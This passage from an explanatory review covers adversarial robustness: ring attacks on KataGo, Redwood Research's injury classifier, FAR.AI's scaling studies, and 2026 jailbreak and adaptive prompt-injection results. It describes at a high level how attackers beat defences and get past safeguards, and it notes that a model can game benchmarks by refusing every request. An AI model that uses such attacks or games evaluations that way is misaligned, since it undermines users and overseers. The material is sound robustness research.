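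Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks from this programme and also built two defences. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring can span much of the board, so it seemed plausible that a network working from local patterns would misjudge it.

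New adversaries beat all three defences. The last column of the table gives the adversary's total training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
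| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total computation includes the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

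All but one of these adversaries use some version of the ring attack. The exception, in the first row, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the attackers' highest win rate fell from 97% against the undefended network to 75% against the May 2024 network and 59% against the network trained for nine rounds. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds of training made the program worse at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of its games against the network it started from.

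The defended programs still fail to escape the ring attack, which requires capturing the weak enemy group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring itself. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can do this virtually every time.

The transformer failed too, so the likely cause is self-play. Rings rarely form when a program plays against itself, and they vary in size, in position and in the stones inside and around them, so the network learns from few examples of each kind. Its learning about some kinds has not carried over to the rest. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce the attacks.

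A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers seems to misjudge rings less often. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared such a network with a purely convolutional one, both trained on a million human games. On 24 existing games played by Wang and colleagues' adversary, the attack probability was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. The mixed network also played better in general. But the test used an old attack, and each defence that Tseng and colleagues studied had also done well against old attacks.

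### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to meet a small version of Christiano's standard, under which a system may make mistakes but never catastrophic ones. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. Any sentence that introduced an injury counted as a catastrophe. A classifier with about 300 million parameters checked each proposed sentence and rejected it if it seemed at all risky.

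Filtering worked well on ordinary stories from the start. About 2.5% of the sentences in the original data contained injuries, and Redwood estimated that only 0.003% would contain them after filtering, even before adversarial training. The classifier rejected more than half of all proposed sentences, but people liked the ones it accepted about as much as unfiltered ones.

Finding a failure by chance would have meant checking some 30,000 sentences, at a cost of about $10,000. Contractors looking for failures, with software that helped them rewrite text, found one every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8 each. Redwood then trained the classifier on several thousand such failures. After that, the contractors needed 26 minutes to find each failure. The failure rate on ordinary stories was 0.002%, too close to the earlier rate to show a difference.

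Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a small gain when the standard is no failures at all. Thirteen doublings from the original 13 minutes would raise it to about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. The first doubling was probably the easiest. Redwood later said that its first account was too positive given how weak the results were.

The project's later classifiers resisted most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, while the earlier classifiers failed on most of the attacks aimed at later ones. This is encouraging, because it suggests that training removed weaknesses without adding many new ones. Redwood's researchers had only about 4,900 examples from the software-assisted attacks, and they thought a much larger model would learn more from each failure.

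### The effect of size

FAR.AI tested this idea with Pythia, a family of open language models with similar designs and the same training text but very different sizes. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports the first results, and *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes later ones for models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and genuine e-mail. The attacker could only add a short string to a text, so the correct answer stayed the same and nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked.

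Model size alone had a weak and erratic effect. On the spam task, the attack success rate fell from about 90% for the smallest models to about 10% for the largest, but the largest were nearly a thousand times bigger. Other tasks showed much less improvement. Chance differences between training runs sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size.

The attacker's computation had a much more regular effect. Each time it grew by a given factor, the odds of success grew by a roughly constant factor. For instance, if ten times the computation triples the odds, successive tenfold increases raise a success rate of 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. Against larger models, the attacker's success rate started lower and the odds rose more slowly, but more computation still helped against all of them.

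Adversarial training worked much better than increasing model size alone. Doubling the computation used for it roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed for the same success rate. But the defender was using orders of magnitude more computation than the attacker, and increasing both in proportion does not narrow that gap. The comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while attackers may have to repeat their computation for each new text.

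Larger models also learned more from each attacked example. Every round of training added 200 attacked texts. On film reviews, a stronger version of the attack succeeded against the larger models 50% of the time after three rounds, and less than 20% of the time after ten. Against smaller models, its success rate levelled off at around 50% after ten rounds. Only the larger models gained much protection against a different method of attack, or against strings placed in the middle of a text when training had put them at the end. But each round takes more computation for a larger model, so these results do not show that larger models need less computation to become robust.

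Gleave concluded that attackers still have a large advantage and that increasing model size does little to change this, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

### Whether robustness is a matter of sample efficiency

The commenter who argued that reward models can rely on human corrections instead of full robustness also claimed more generally that poor robustness in this setting amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that the model learns too little from each correction. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so on this view ordinary progress should solve most of the problem, and developers have commercial reasons to pursue that progress.

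FAR.AI's results support part of this argument. Its larger models needed fewer attacked texts, ended up more robust and resisted unfamiliar attacks better. Redwood's small gain from several thousand failures is also what we would expect from a small model if the argument is right.

The results from Go are harder to reconcile with this view. The defended version of KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary in each of nine rounds, and it still lost to new versions of an attack that a person can learn to avoid from one explanation. Its superhuman skill at Go did not make it efficient at learning to resist the attack. However, KataGo was trained only on Go, and its strength comes from enormous numbers of games. A large language model trained on much more varied material may generalise better from a few corrections.

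The disagreement is therefore about how the number of corrections grows as attacks vary in more ways. Suppose attacks vary in 20 independent ways, each with two options. A model that learns the effect of each option separately might need a few dozen examples, while one that must see every combination would need more than a million. FAR.AI's side of the discussion feared something like the second case, and the many kinds of ring in Go resemble it. The tests on language models covered only a few similar attacks, so they cannot rule out the second case.

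The argument also applies only while people are monitoring the system and correcting it. A deployed system may face an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and correcting the system afterwards does not undo the damage. Attackers can use better models to search for weaknesses too, so a defender's gains in efficiency may not improve the defender's position relative to them.

### Why robustness is harder to measure in language models

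FAR.AI could measure robustness easily because its models only had to choose between two labels. Most language models write free text for any purpose. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes every stage of research on their robustness harder.

An attack on a language model usually counts as successful if the answer is harmful, which people judge differently depending on the context. This is less clear-cut than checking whether an image classifier's label is wrong. There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may write, and a pixel limit like 8/255 has no obvious equivalent for text. Some apparent successes mean little because the model tells the user nothing new, as when it repeats harmful text the user supplied.

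Searching for attacks is also harder with language models than with image classifiers. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow gradients, but words can only be swapped for other words. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks on language models than automatic methods did. A developer who wants to train against strong attacks, or test a defence with them, therefore cannot rely only on an algorithm like projected gradient descent.

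Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can hide failures. Suppose the judge misses 10 out of every 100 harmful answers, and a developer uses the same judge as a filter. The filter blocks the other 90, and the benchmark then finds no harmful answers, although 10 got through. A model can score perfectly by refusing every request, so a fair test must also measure usefulness. Developers of closed models sometimes change them without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

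Rando and colleagues recommend more work on small, precisely defined problems, arguing that if researchers cannot solve those, there is little hope for the vaguer ones. This may be too pessimistic, because the image benchmark requires a correct answer to every attacked picture, whereas a language model can often decline to answer, and its developer can monitor and block users. Rando and colleagues acknowledge a similar view, that preventing one kind of behaviour may be simpler than being right every time. They are still correct that without precise definitions it is hard to tell whether such protections are improving.

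### Language models in 2026

Two kinds of attack matter most for deployed language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user's interests.

Leading models have become much better at resisting known prompt injections. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fixed collections of attacks had stopped working on these models by mid-2025. When other researchers then let attackers adapt to each of twelve popular defences, success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%, much as adaptive attacks had broken thirteen image defences in 2020. By autumn 2026, existing attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent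 Gemini models and some Claude models, but these attacks had not been adapted to those models.

Kurakin and colleagues found that automated, adaptive attackers could mislead even the most resistant models they tested, and that more capable attackers succeeded more often. The result probably overstates the risk to users of Gemini, because the team had switched off the protections outside the model and because the planted instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse.

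A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. In the same tests, open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resisted poorly, although they score well on standard capability benchmarks. This fits FAR.AI's finding that greater size does little to improve resistance without training specifically for it.

Safeguards against misuse have a similar record. In July 2026, an international group of more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes and universities warned that models in circulation beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks and had safeguards that people could consistently circumvent. The failure of older attacks suggests that the best safeguards now take more effort to get past, but people evidently still can.

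Many language models also accept pictures, so an attacker with access to the weights can again use gradients to alter pixels. It is unclear how well current models resist this, because OpenAI tested its reasoning models on altered photographs without using those models' gradients. Even large modern image classifiers can fail completely under ℓ∞ attacks if they have had no adversarial training, so a multimodal model without such training is unlikely to withstand a white-box attack on its images. But outsiders cannot compute gradients for a model whose weights are secret.
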